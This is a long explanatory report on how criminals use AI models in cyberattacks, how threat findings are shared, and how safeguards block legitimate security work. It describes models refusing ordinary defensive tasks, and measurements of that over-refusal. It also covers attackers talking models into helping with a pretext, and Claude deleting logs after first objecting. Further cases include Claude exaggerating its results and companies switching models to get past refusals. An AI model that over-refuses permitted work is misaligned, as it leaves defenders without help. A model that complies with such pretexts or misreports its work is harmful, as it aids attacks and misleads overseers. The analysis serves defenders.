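Some malware contains signs of AI in its text. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw on a mass scale. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular system administration tool. Google concluded with "high confidence" that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and write the exploit. The script contained tutorial-style explanations, neat textbook formatting and a made-up severity score.

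These features are better evidence about who wrote the script than about who found the flaw, since a person could find a flaw by hand and ask a model to write the code. Google also pointed to the type of flaw, a mistaken exception in the program's logic, which conventional scanners tend to miss and advanced models are good at spotting. Skilled human reviewers also find such errors. Google worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw and believes it may have prevented the attack.

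Two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations contain large amounts of filler code that makes them look harmless. One, LONGSTREAM, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. The other, CANFAIL, has comments explaining that certain blocks of code are never used. A person trying to disguise malware would have little reason to point out the filler, so these comments are fairly good evidence that a model wrote them.

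The absence of such signs proves little because attackers can remove them. Some propaganda operators described in Anthropic's September 2026 report told Claude to remove signs of automated writing, and a malware author could do the same.

### Malware that calls a model

Other malware sends requests to a model while it runs. An analyst may find a prompt, the model's name or an API key inside the program. Any of these is direct evidence that the program's author meant to use AI, but not that the program infected any computers or that the model's answers were useful. The key may be stolen, but the developer that issued it can still cancel it.

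The security company ESET was the first to identify PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. The first public reports described this as a way to keep the program from being closed. Google's analysts then found that the operators could give it other goals, and that it could capture a victim's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it. If the victim tries to remove the program, it blocks the "Uninstall" button with an invisible overlay.

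Google runs the model, the operating system and the main app store, so it could do more about PROMPTSPY than ESET could. Google disabled the assets linked to the activity, checked its store for infected apps and found none. But the operators had designed the program so they could change its keys and servers remotely, so cancelling one key would stop it only until they supplied another.

Google's several roles also helped in other cases. Its incident responders at Mandiant worked on many break-ins connected to TeamPCP, a criminal group that hid a password stealer in widely used software. One compromised package, LiteLLM, connects companies' programs to AI models, so the thieves may have obtained many AI keys. Responders who find a stolen Gemini key can alert the colleagues who run Gemini. Google also saw propagandists use Gemini to draft articles and create images, but did not find the results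 in circulation. However, Google is judging its own product when it says it does not believe the criminals with the two-factor exploit used Gemini. Google does not explain in its report how it ruled this out, and outsiders have no access to the logs.

### PromptLock, an academic prototype

On August 27, 2025, ESET (2025) announced the discovery of PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. The program contained fixed prompts that told a freely available model to write scripts as it ran. Those prompts were also the basis for whether the program copied or encrypted a victim's files. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a Google-owned site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. From the start, ESET considered PromptLock a proof of concept rather than a working criminal tool.

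Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University, built PromptLock with colleagues to demonstrate that language models could carry out a complete ransomware attack. ESET learned this two days after announcing its discovery of the ransomware, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The confusion arose because the team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal, iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported. ESET added an update to *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) on September 3, but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

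ESET read the code correctly, but the code could not show who had made it or why, and there was no victim or ransom demand to provide that information. PromptLock ran on a freely available model, so there may also have been no developer with account records that could have settled the question sooner. Readers who see a headline about the "first AI-powered ransomware" may still assume that criminals are using it.

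### Criminals' own servers

The most detailed outside evidence comes from working files that attackers leave exposed on the internet. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, was trying out new ways to track hackers when it found extensive conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. It published its first findings on February 25, 2026. It delayed the full report until April 10 to give affected organisations more time to respond, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

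Gambit concluded that one attacker broke into nine government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* reported that more than 1,000 prompts led to more than 5,000 commands. The attacker claimed to be hunting for bugs for a reward. Claude objected when told to delete logs and hide the command history, because a legitimate tester needs those records, but it later complied with the attacker's requests. Gambit said the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

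The evidence that the attacker used AI is very strong because the developers confirmed it. Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). OpenAI also banned accounts and thanked Gambit for getting in touch. Gambit said ChatGPT had advised the attacker on moving through networks and on the risk of detection, but OpenAI said its tools had refused requests that broke its rules. Both statements could be true if some of the attacker's questions looked like ordinary technical ones.

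The thefts are less certain. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied a breach. The tax authority also dismissed the report, according to SC Media. Public bodies have reasons to deny a break-in, but Gambit also had reasons to want attention, because it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its findings. The company also argues in a post, *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), that investment in prevention has not kept attackers out.

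A conversation with a model is weaker evidence of theft than the stolen files. Anthropic found in the November 2025 spying case that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, so a claim of success in a transcript may be wrong. The best test would be to compare a sample of the recovered data with the agencies' own records, which requires their cooperation.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, repeats the case in its public register of AI incidents but adds little to this evidence. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) acknowledges the official denials but treats the breach as real based on "the report and expert analysis", an explanation the OECD labels as AI-generated. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built on Gambit's work and added new information. It published the fingerprints of three security certificates and the addresses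 of the servers that used them, dated from February to June 2026. Other defenders can search their own records for these.

Gambit found a second set of logs on the exposed servers of a ransomware operation called Aurora. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* reported that an operator used the coding agent Cursor inside ten target organisations over six weeks in April and May 2026. Reuters counted at least seven confirmed breaches, which is a separate finding from the activity recorded in the attacker's logs. In another case, Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reported that a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code during intrusions into six organisations in late June, including an Australian energy utility.

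Evidence that attackers leave behind over-represents careless attackers. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analysed such files and found that most attackers had persuaded models to help without using sophisticated methods. Talos concluded that safeguards "did not provide much protection". However, someone who gives up after several refusals is less likely to carry out an attack and leave files for Talos to find, so the sample probably understates how often safeguards work.

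### Criminal forums

Forums show what criminals want to buy and what they believe about AI. Researchers at Sophos found people selling keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and advertising voice bots for telephone fraud. The researchers have also seen more offers to hire or work with AI specialists since January 2026. Sophos' *AI in the underground* notes that the researchers did not verify the sellers' claims about what their tools could do.

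Forum advertisements for AI tools are poor evidence that the tools work. One seller offered an updated version of Cobalt Strike, an established tool for testing and attacking networks, with a connection to Claude. Sophos sees this kind of branding mostly as a way to sell convenience and automation. Other forum members doubted that AI was useful or worried that it would take their work writing malware.

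Forum discussion can also repeat the news. One forum's administrator posted about the attack on the Mexican government, which prompted members to discuss it. An analyst who counted that thread as separate evidence would count Gambit's findings twice.

### The complaint about Anthropic's November 2025 report

When a developer finds misuse, outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) drew complaints from security specialists within days. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that it had "no indicators of compromise" and described ordinary tools that defenders could already detect. Another specialist, who writes as djnn, said a threat report normally includes web domains, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and their techniques, matched to MITRE's catalogue. Without these, a company could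 not check whether the same group had attacked it.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. More technical detail would have helped with Easterly's questions, but it would not have settled LeCun's accusation, which was about motive.

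Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but did not want to share them with the general public. Private sharing can protect many networks without telling the attackers which of their servers defenders have identified. But it leaves out organisations that have no agreement, and independent researchers cannot check the findings. Klein also gave some of the missing context, saying that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

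Anthropic's September 2026 report goes much further, with sections of indicators for several of its cyber cases. These include the network addresses the attackers connected from, the places they sent stolen data, and the identifiers of their Telegram groups. The report also names seven pieces of malware used by the Russian espionage group and describes step by step how several attackers arranged their AI agents.

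The dating-app case is an example of Anthropic publishing some findings and sharing others privately. The company published the operator's domains, a proxy address, two app package names and several of the apps' brands. It told Apple and Google who had published the apps in their stores and how the apps had evaded review, and it told other AI developers about the use of their models.

A company that finds one of these addresses in its records has good reason to investigate. But the match does not confirm that the attackers used AI, and outsiders still have to rely largely on Anthropic's word for that. Indicators also go out of date, because attackers replace their servers and an innocent customer may later rent the same address.

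### Channels for sharing findings

Most of the sharing described so far happened through direct contact, as when Gambit approached OpenAI. This is fast and can include sensitive details, but it depends on knowing whom to contact.

AI developers also have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities specific to advanced AI. Sharing is important because criminals often use several companies' models. Industry information-sharing centres, such as FS-ISAC for finance, collect reports from their members and pass on warnings. A bank may learn from them about a fraud that has hit a competitor, but usually not about the prompts behind it.

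| Channel | What people share | Who receives it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Account details, stolen keys, logs, names of victims | The developer, victim or company concerned | Depends on personal contacts and trust |
| Frontier Model Forum | Threats and weaknesses specific to advanced AI | Member developers | Security firms and victims are outside it |
| Industry sharing centres | Indicators and attack methods | Member companies | Members may never learn whether AI was involved |
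| Government agencies | Reports from victims and developers; public warnings | Police, cyber agencies, affected industries | Public warnings often omit names and amounts |
| Published threat reports | Case studies and selected indicators | Anyone, including the attackers | The publisher chooses the cases |
| Verizon's yearly breach report | Combined statistics | Anyone | Too late and too general to stop a current attack |
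| MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue | Shared names for techniques | Anyone | As of June 2026, no entries for autonomous AI conduct |

Anthropic analyzed 11 months of data on threat actors for Verizon's 2026 report, and Guru and colleagues later extended the analysis to a full year. Figures like these can help a company decide what to spend money on, but they contain nothing that would identify a particular attacker.

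MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue had entries for every technique that Guru and colleagues recorded, but none for an AI agent that runs an attack by itself. This gap affects what defenders can describe and count, because an attack run by such an agent could look the same as one typed by hand in a report that lists only ATT&CK techniques. In June 2026 Anthropic was discussing changes with MITRE and proposed new categories that would apply across all stages of an attack.

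Companies have used other vocabularies. Google described PROMPTSPY using entries from ATLAS, a separate MITRE catalogue of AI-related attacks. These entries include deploying an AI agent and generating malicious commands. OpenAI classified the phishing accounts with terms such as "LLM-Assisted Post-Compromise Activity". Until companies use the same classification system, it will be hard to add up their cases.

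### What holds sharing back

Privacy is the most obvious obstacle to sharing findings. A malware fingerprint contains nothing personal, but a conversation with a model may include stolen medical records, a fraud victim's messages or the words of someone the developer has wrongly suspected. Companies can often share the domain or key and withhold the conversation, which protects people but leaves outsiders without the evidence they would need to judge what the model did.

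If developers exchange lists of banned customers, a mistaken ban at one company could shut an innocent person out of all of them. Because developers are competitors, an agreement to refuse the same customers could also raise questions under competition law. Sharing technical indicators is much less of a problem. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. Developers also have a commercial reason not to publish their failures, because rivals could use them in advertising.

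Customers may sue a victim that admits a breach, and a researcher who names the wrong company or culprit may be sued for defamation. In 2015 the US Congress passed a law that protects companies from some legal claims when they share threat indicators, if they meet certain conditions, including removing irrelevant personal information. The law covers information needed to describe or identify a threat, which fits a server address better than a whole conversation. Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so companies cannot rely on the protection being permanent.

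### Responsibilities of researchers who find misuse

Researchers who find misuse should tell the developer and the victims before they tell the public. The developer can close accounts and look for related ones, and the victim can remove the intruder and change passwords. Researchers should give each party only the information it can use. The developer may need the key, the times of the requests and a few identifying prompts, but will seldom need a victim's tax records. If a victim does not respond, a national cyber-response team can try to reach it. Researchers can also announce a finding but hold back details that might interfere with the response, as Gambit did when it delayed its full report.

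Researchers should also claim no more about AI than their evidence supports. A useful report separates four questions that headlines tend to merge: whether someone used a model, which tasks it did, whether the attack succeeded, and whether it would have succeeded without AI. Server logs may show in detail whether a model was used and for what. The last question is usually a matter of judgment, because nobody can rerun the attack without the model. Researchers who build prototypes should also label them before uploading them to a service that others search for real malware. A note inside the PromptLock files could have prevented them from being mistaken for real malware.

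Researchers should not publish working attack tools, because criminals may use them. Sophos saw a forum member recommend Metatron, a free AI assistant for penetration testers, as a legitimate tool that criminals could use. Google found threat actors experimenting with a public add-on for Claude Code that contains records of more than 85,000 past software flaws. Both tools have legitimate uses. Defenders need enough detail to recognise an attack and test their protection against it, but researchers can usually provide this with file fingerprints, server addresses and a description of the program's behaviour. They can share a working sample privately with security firms that need to examine it.

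## How safeguards block legitimate security work

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechCrunch in July 2026 that reading code can reveal a possible flaw but often cannot confirm it, so penetration testers try to exploit it. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the interviews, explains that a suspected flaw may be harmless because an attacker cannot reach the faulty code, because the flaw matters only in a rare configuration, or because it does not allow what the programmers feared.

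Exploiting a suspected flaw under controlled conditions usually shows whether it is real. It also shows how much damage an attacker could do, so the company can decide which flaws to repair first. Once there is a patch, the tester repeats the attack to see whether it still works.

### From a suspected flaw to a tested patch

Suppose a company sells booking software to dental clinics. An automated scan warns one of its engineers about the library that resizes patients' photographs. According to a public report, a specially made picture can cause the library to run commands on the server. The engineer sets up an isolated copy of the product with made-up patient records and asks an AI model for help at each step.

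The last column assumes a safeguard about as strict as Fable 5's. Anthropic says that model's classifiers block searches for vulnerabilities as well as exploits.

| Step | Request to the model | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand | Explain the public report | Answered |
| 2. Locate | Check whether uploaded pictures reach the faulty code | Possibly blocked, as a search for a vulnerability |
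| 3. Confirm | Make a test picture that triggers the flaw | Blocked, as an exploit |
| 4. Rank | Find out whether the commands could reach patient records | Blocked |
| 5. Repair | Update the library and reject malformed pictures | Usually answered, sometimes flagged by mistake |
| 6. Verify | Try variations of the test picture on the patched copy | Blocked |

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* ranks such requests in a similar order. Scanning a company's own code for common flaws contributes little to an attack, while writing an exploit for the flaws found completes most of an attack's technical work.

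The engineer could skip the blocked steps and install the new version of the library, which is often sensible when the update is ready and easy to install. But if the update would take the clinics offline for a day, the company needs to know how serious the flaw is before it chooses a date. The engineer's patch can also be incomplete. If it covers one picture format but misses another, step 6 would reveal the mistake before an attacker finds it.

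### Measured refusals

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about defenders' requests. The researchers, who work at Scale AI, which tests models, collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, and the students had no special access.

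Campbell and colleagues counted 12.2% of the responses as refusals. The refusal rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. It was highest for requests to make a system more secure (43.8%) and to analyse malware (34.3%). The models refused none of the requests to analyse logs.

The models refused more often when students said their work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition, the students' defensive role or their permission, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements but kept the technical request, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attacks because attackers often make such claims. The highest rate they report is 50%, for prompts that both stated authorisation and contained words such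 as "exploit". This is weak evidence, because the other published rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

The counting method also inflates the refusal rates. Software counted responses as refusals if they contained set phrases such as "potentially malicious" or "could be used for", which might also appear in a helpful answer about malware. In a check of 200 responses, the software counted 50% as refusals and human reviewers counted 35%, so Campbell and colleagues treat their rates as upper bounds. Answers about malware probably contain these phrases more often than answers about logs, so the differences between tasks are also less certain. The three models tested also date from 2024.

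*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models as agents and found that they both refused harmless tasks and failed to refuse harmful ones. The first test used harmless practice websites that looked real from the outside. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13%. The second test used realistic versions of government, healthcare, power and transport sites, which the researchers think a model should always refuse to attack. Six of the eight models refused 5% of these tasks or fewer. Models examined the site first and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

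Making these models refuse more often would have stopped them from helping with some requests they should have refused, but it would also have blocked more legitimate security work. The models mostly relied on superficial clues about the target, so they needed better information about it.

A model can fail a security task without refusing it. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, ran open-weight models 1,500 times on 30 small defensive tasks. Google's official Gemma 4 31B never visibly refused under its standard instructions, but it succeeded in only one of 150 runs. When told that the work was authorised, it failed all 50 runs on a subset of the tasks. None of the models tested could reliably do the equivalent of steps 3 and 6 in the dental example, so their main obstacle was a lack of ability.

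An earlier study, *PurpCode* (2025), tested models on two sets of harmless coding requests that sounded like security work, one with 750 prompts and the other with 589. A model trained to write safer code answered over 90% of them appropriately and refused less often than OpenAI's o4-mini or the Qwen3 models.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported OpenAI's tests of more advanced security work, such as combining exploits and gaining administrator privileges. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of these requests, while a version for approved defenders answered 95%. OpenAI meant the ordinary model to decline this work, so the 1.5% reflects policy more than classifier errors. The policy still blocks authorised testers who don't have special access.

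None of these studies sampled everyday requests from security professionals using Fable 5 or Astra with all safeguards on, so the false refusal rate that matters most to those professionals is still unknown.

### Accounts from blocked defenders

Professionals' accounts cover newer models and real work, but they cannot show how often safeguards block legitimate work. Soon after Fable 5 came out, security specialist Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user switched to the weaker model. He thought the safeguards reacted to keywords, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Campbell and colleagues found that keywords alone predicted refusals poorly in older models, and that a prompt's general meaning predicted them much better. Their study did not cover Fable's classifiers, so Suiche could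 still be right about those.

The people interviewed in July disagreed about how much the safeguards matter. An employee of a smartphone component maker said the model stopped work as soon as it recognised a security task, which made it almost useless for finding flaws. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, argued that such policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models. But Antipov also describes researchers who were not much troubled, because they used AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the exploit trading company Crowdfense, said colleagues used the leading cloud models mainly for reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form) and preferred to search for flaws on local systems to keep the results private.

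In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), the software developer ./techtipsy writes that he asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards interrupted the work. He switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the result. This closely matches the dental example, except that the safeguard stopped him after the model had found the flaw. He does not publish his prompts, so readers cannot tell which request caused the block.

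The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its responders first sent the attackers' commands and exploits to leading commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The responders then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the days such work would usually need. The company does not report how much time it lost before switching models. It stated that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

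These accounts probably over-represent bad experiences, because people who had no trouble have little reason to write a blog post or call a journalist. Still, they show that safeguards have interrupted real repairs and a real investigation, which a laboratory test could not show.

### Weighing a blocked defender against an assisted criminal

A developer that has only the text of a request has to choose between two errors. It can block some defenders or help some criminals. The better choice depends on how many legitimate requests arrive for each criminal one (*n*), the cost of blocking a legitimate request (*C*), and the extra harm a criminal could do with the answer (*H*). If blocking worked perfectly, the developer should block when

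H > n × C

The figures below are invented.

| Request | *n* | *C* | *H* | Cost of blocking (*n* × *C*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a company's own code for common mistakes | 10,000 | $10 | $2,000 | $100,000 | Answer |
| Write an exploit for a known flaw | 200 | $300 | $60,000 | $60,000 | Too close to call |
| Combine several unknown flaws in widely used software | 20 | $2,000 | $5 million | $40,000 | Block |

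Blocking is still the better choice in the last row, even though each blocked defender there loses far more than one in the first. In the middle row, a small change in any figure decides whether the developer should block or answer. If the defender is responding to a live attack and the delay costs $3,000 instead of $300, the developer should answer. The developer should also answer if the classifier misses half the criminals, because blocking would then prevent only $30,000 of harm at the same cost to defenders.

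*H* counts only harm that the criminal could not have done without the answer. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, relied on this point after the Hugging Face break-in. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his view that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". This is a good argument for removing limits on tasks that freely available models do equally well, but it does not justify removing them on tasks where the restricted model is better.

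The restricted models are also improving. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in December 2026 two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute had hardened the network and planted no route into it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A criminal could do more harm with such a model, so *H* rises. But *C* rises too, because defenders facing stronger attacks lose more when they cannot use the best tools.

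*H* is the hardest of the three figures to estimate. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* points out that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, so an average depends heavily on rare disasters. Developers therefore have reason to be cautious about the most dangerous requests, but this is a poor reason to block routine code reviews.

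The mix of users may change as well. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that doctors and engineers seldom misuse dangerous knowledge because their long training also teaches them professional ethics. AI gives similar abilities to people without that training. If many of them are criminals, there will be fewer legitimate requests for each criminal one, and blocking becomes more attractive. But many newcomers are ordinary programmers trying to protect their own products, like the developer who wrote in November.

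### The developers' reply

Developers argue that their safeguards do not affect most programming. When OpenAI introduced rerouting in February 2026, it expected the measure to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Even if that is true, the measure could still affect a large share of security work. If security work makes up 1% of all requests, rerouting half of it would affect only 0.5% of traffic.

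*SkillShield* (2026) supports the claim about ordinary programming. It tested six models on 731 harmless software tasks, with each of five existing security defences in turn, and recorded no refusals on safety grounds. Adding some of the paper's own security rules increased refusals, in one case to 16.3%. The worst results came from rules based on examples of past failures, which used broad warning signs that harmless tasks can share. These were general programming tasks, so the study cannot show how often safeguards interrupt someone looking for a vulnerability.

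Developers also say they adjust their thresholds after release, and Fable 5's biology safeguards are the clearest example. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly accepted many false alarms at launch because misuse could have been catastrophic. Two months later, in August 2026, it updated the classifiers, which cut switches to the weaker model on biology questions by 85% in Anthropic's tests, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026) reported. Professional biological research and drug development remained restricted.

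Anthropic added a stricter classifier to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards that summer in response to the US export controls, and promised to refine it. Dozens of security leaders warned that the government's intervention could weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios the intervention had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". This is an overstatement, because the models still help with some of this work. But a developer that has just lost permission to offer its model abroad has a strong reason to accept more refusals of legitimate requests.

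Finally, users can report mistakes. OpenAI tells them when it has rerouted a request and provides a command for reporting an error. These reports can improve the classifier over time by supplying examples of legitimate work, but they are less useful to an incident responder who needs an answer within the hour.

### Whether refusals push professionals to unrestricted models

Some professionals do switch models after a refusal, as the responders at Hugging Face and the developer in November did. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes security companies redesigning their products so that another model, sometimes an open-weight one on their own computers, takes over when the first refuses. In one exercise at the security company ExtraHop, many models refused to investigate signs that someone was exploiting a Windows flaw.

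Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a study of the Hugging Face break-in, advises companies to test an open-weight model before an emergency. In an article for SANS, a security training organisation, he argues that companies need a tested model as a fallback because an exception process does not serve as one.

But professionals have other reasons to use these models. Hugging Face noted that running GLM-5.2 on its own systems kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Crowdfense wanted to keep its discoveries secret, which would be a reason to work locally even if commercial models never refused anything. Palo Alto Networks found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests, so a security company may want several models anyway.

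Some people who say safeguards block legitimate security work also stand to gain from that claim. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone’s permission". Forlini notes that Delangue's business is built around open-source AI.

Switching is also harder for most companies than it was for Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open-weight models. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that defenders should control their own safeguards, but acknowledges that buying the necessary processors can take months and that few security teams have staff who can run them. One option it suggests is keeping a commercial model for most work and sending only the refused requests to a private one.

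Removing a model's refusals does not reliably make it better at security work. David and Gervais compared four models with versions that other people had modified to refuse less. The modified Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0% of runs, compared with 0.7% for the official version, but it was also much better at ordinary programming, so fewer refusals may not explain the gain. The modified versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 did no better than the originals.

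The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Thompson's, which is that refusals lead some professionals to add an unrestricted model for particular tasks. Nobody has counted how many do this or how many have stopped using the commercial models. Cisco Talos advises security teams to record how often models refuse their requests. If teams also recorded which model they used next, comparing records from before and after a change like Anthropic's stricter classifier in July would show whether more of them switch when refusals increase.

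## Verified access for security professionals

Under a verified-access programme, a developer relaxes some safeguards for users whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program (CVP). Both aim to reduce the refusals that interrupt legitimate security work.

Checking who is asking changes the earlier calculation, which weighed the harm from a criminal request against the cost of blocking defenders. That cost depends on how many legitimate requests arrive for each criminal one, and vetting raises this ratio. Suppose a programme admits 80% of the defenders who apply but only 5% of the criminals. The ratio becomes 16 times higher, which changes the earlier invented figures as follows:

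| Request | Harm from one criminal request | Cost of blocking the public | Cost of blocking vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit for a known flaw | $60,000 | $60,000 | $960,000 |
| Combine several unknown flaws in widely used software | $5 million | $40,000 | $640,000 |

The developer clearly should answer the first request from a vetted user but still block the second. To justify answering the second, its vetting would have to turn away more than 99% of the criminals while admitting 80% of the defenders. Developers therefore ask for more evidence before they allow more dangerous work. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of vetting, because criminals who can pass a strict check are likely to be better organised than the rest and able to do more harm.

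### From application to withdrawal

The engineer at the dental-software company, who needed to confirm a flaw and test a patch, would probably want Defense Access, the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers. It covers checking whether suspected vulnerabilities are real. According to Anthropic, an administrator at the engineer's company would submit one application for everyone, describing the team's security work and giving the company's legal name, address and registration number. The applicant also shows a physical identity document, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie.

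A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence that Anthropic can check with somebody else. An established firm can point to a recognised testing accreditation, full membership in FIRST (an international association of incident response teams) or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without any of these needs all of the following:

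- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months.

A company's own red team must show that its employer runs a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

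Applicants must also protect their accounts. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires a second check at sign-in and API keys that the customer replaces at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the second check must resist phishing. A hardware security key does this because it responds only to the genuine website, so a copied sign-in page can't capture anything reusable. Long-lived API keys will stop working on the same date, and Anthropic recommends a system that issues temporary credentials instead. Red Team applicants must also have background checks, devices the organisation controls and limits on outbound network connections. Applicants attest that these controls are in place, which is a weaker guarantee than an inspection.

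After approving an applicant, Anthropic relaxes its cyber safeguards to the level of the applicant's tier. Its safeguards for biology and other fields stay on, and some cyber activities remain forbidden to everyone. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs so that automated systems can check them for misuse and people can review what the systems flag. It may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

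Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Even two days is too long for someone responding to a break-in, so a security team has to apply before it needs access.

### What changes after approval

A model can still refuse an approved customer's requests after the developer switches off a classifier, because training has taught the model to decline them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that relaxing the safeguards under Daybreak Blue, the lower of the company's two tiers, raised the share of advanced security requests that GPT-5.6 Sol completed in a test from 1.5% to only 2.0%.

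OpenAI therefore trains separate models for the higher tier, Daybreak Red. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the same requests, and researchers with access complained of persistent refusals. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%. The test consisted of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so Blue's low score doesn't show that the tier is useless.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives an example of what the lower tier could add. A user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw. The ordinary model declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. The same model with trusted access writes the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to run it on. It still declines to attack a live address, which only GPT-5.5-Cyber will do. The engineer in the dental example needs the private demonstration,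 while a penetration tester may need the live attack.

The more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this partly to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. Approved teams may therefore want both models.

### How the two programmes grew

OpenAI was first, introducing a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 together with GPT-5.3-Codex, whose classifiers could interrupt security work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* set out an identity check for individuals, a request process for companies and an invitation-only programme for researchers who needed more permissive models.

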